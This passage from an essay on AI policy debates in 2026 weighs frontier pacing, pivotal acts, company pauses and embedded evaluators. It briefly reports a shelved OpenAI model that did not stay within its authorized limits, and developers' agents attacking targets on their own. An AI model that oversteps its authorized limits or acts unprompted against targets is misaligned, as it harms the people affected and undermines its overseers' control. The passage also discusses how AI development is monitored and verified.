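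Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects it to take much longer. He argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. If he is right and the methods arrive ten years after dangerous AI would have, the risk during those ten years is 39 percent with no slowdown and still 33 percent with a two-year slowdown.

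The leaders also can't gain more time than the length of their lead unless the followers slow down too. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose a Chinese company is nine months behind and keeps its speed while the Americans halve theirs. It catches up after 18 months, at a point the Americans could have reached in nine at full speed. The slowdown has then gained nine months, and continuing it would put the Americans behind.

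Amodei wants to protect the lead with export controls on chips, among other measures. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to keep racing anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely.

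The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticizes the plan for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time. It describes a model of a two-player race in which the leader may pause while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its chip supply is cut. If that is right, sharing evidence of danger with China would do more for a joint slowdown than export controls, though the controls might still gain time if China refused to cooperate.

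Amodei's second essay also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research, and Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds 14 days absurdly short. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI developers to people driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who need to stop rather than slow down. He assumes for the sake of argument that self-improvement would reach the level that worries him after six more generations of Anthropic's models. Six waits of 14 days would total only 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close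 to Amodei's extra year or two. The actual delay would be shorter, because developers could keep working with their older models during the waits.

### Leaders who stopped, and leaders who didn't

The argument for a pivotal act assumes that the hazard won't fall far enough by itself, and a common reason for believing this is that competition prevents any developer from stopping. OpenAI's behavior in 2026 shows that competition doesn't always prevent this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that the summer's security breach forced the company to pause model training. OpenAI announced another pause in September, and Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that it had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

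OpenAI presumably lost revenue and some of its position in the race by giving up a major release. But the interruption was short, and the company had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Commercial interest may also explain part of the decision, since few customers want a model that exceeds its instructions. The episode is good evidence that a leading company will stop for weeks when it sees a concrete fault, but much weaker evidence that it would pause for several years over a danger its own tests don't reveal.

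A short pause by one company also does little to reduce cumulative risk directly. If the annual risk were 5 percent and OpenAI accounted for a third of it, a two-month pause would avoid about 0.3 percentage points of risk. The pause would reduce risk more if the company used the time to fix a fault that would otherwise remain in all its later models.

Anthropic made sacrifices too. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It had also postponed the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better.

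Outsiders can't easily check the six-week delay because they didn't know the original schedule. Tech Trenches nevertheless believes the delay was real, since Anthropic had already reported one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. How much the delay cost Anthropic is harder to establish. The company released other models on 9 November, and its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

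Other evidence supports the pessimists. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its earlier pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Under such a policy, a company slows down only when it is well ahead, which may not be when the danger is greatest. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a critic's list of complaints that includes this change and a later comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Supporters of a pivotal act also want the most careful group to be first.

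Anthropic was speeding up its AI development while its chief executive called for a slowdown. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

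Governments were no more willing to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. A proposal to slow down can look like a bid for monopoly if it comes with measures to keep the other side behind. The US and Chinese governments did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. It may help prevent misunderstandings, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

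### Hazard from the leaders themselves

In the usual picture of a pivotal act, a careful group builds AGI first and has to protect the world from careless groups behind it. The incidents of 2026 came from two of the leading developers, one of which was founded mainly for safety. Amodei wrote that every leading company should act as if the most serious incident had happened to it.

This changes what a pivotal act could achieve. Suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points of yearly hazard come from the leader and 3 from everyone else. If the leader stops all the others but keeps developing AI in the same way, the hazard falls to 2 percent. The risk over 50 years is then 63 percent, not counting the risk of the act itself, compared with 92 percent if nobody acts. To remove the rest, the leader would also have to stop or fix its own projects.

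The same faults would make a pivotal act more dangerous. If a developer's agents have attacked targets on their own, the developer has particular reason to doubt that it can build an AI that attacks only the targets its operators choose.

Supporters can answer that none of today's companies is the adequate project MIRI described, so the incidents don't show what a better one would do. The incidents also caused little damage, and a developer can learn from such failures before its systems become more powerful. This defense is fair in principle, but the first group to reach AGI will probably be one of today's leading companies, and getting there first doesn't make a company safe.

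Pacing, by contrast, slows the leading companies, including whichever one proposes it, but does little about followers who refuse to join. As smaller groups get closer to building dangerous AI, more of the risk would come from outside the arrangement, and governments would need something like the binding agreements that MIRI wants.

### What voluntary commitments can show

Public pledges are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what a company will do when slowing down would hurt its business. Suppose half of the companies would slow down when it mattered. If 90 percent of these make a public pledge, and so do 60 percent of the others, a pledge raises the probability that a company would slow down from 50 to only 60 percent. Now suppose that half of the companies that would slow down would also give up a valuable release for safety, but only a tenth of the others would. Giving up such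 a release would raise the probability from 50 to 83 percent. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is therefore better evidence than Altman's endorsement of Amodei's essay, as long as the release was valuable and safety was the reason.

Even a sincere commitment can change, as Anthropic's earlier pause pledge did. The company's leaders may have meant it at the time, then found that competition made it too hard to keep. New owners could add to this pressure. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, notes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern about AI did not lead him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

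Embedded evaluators can make promises easier to check. METR's report on Anthropic's speed, begun before the September commitment, is an encouraging example. Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with its researchers, and METR published a conclusion that was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown. But Anthropic also redacted a lot, partly to protect trade secrets and partly to avoid showing others how to go faster, which makes METR's work harder to check.

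By December, the commitment to employee-like access had run into similar problems. According to thezvi, Anthropic and OpenAI had given evaluators some access, but less than "employee-like" implied, because they also wanted to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence. It says that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, and that one of METR's funders has personal ties to Anthropic. An evaluator that depends on the company it evaluates for income has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

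Measuring the pace of AI is also difficult. Amodei compares his proposed speed limit to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express replies that satellites can count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering ordinary questions. In November OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had improved over time. It asked other companies to do the same and proposed using the measure to pace AI development. This would give the companies a common measure, but someone would have to check that each company reported it honestly and did not hide its best model.

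Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without such backing can tell the public that a company has broken its promise, but can't make the company stop. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommended similar evaluators in September, is voluntary, so it doesn't provide that backing.

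Amodei agrees that self-regulation by large technology companies should not be trusted as a complete solution, and he wants Congress to make the main commitments mandatory. But a law would create a new concentration of power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses at length how to make AI trustworthy but never explains how to keep regulators trustworthy once they can shut AI down. Critch's proposal that public bodies, rather than AGI developers, should hold the power to destroy AI hardware raises the same question.
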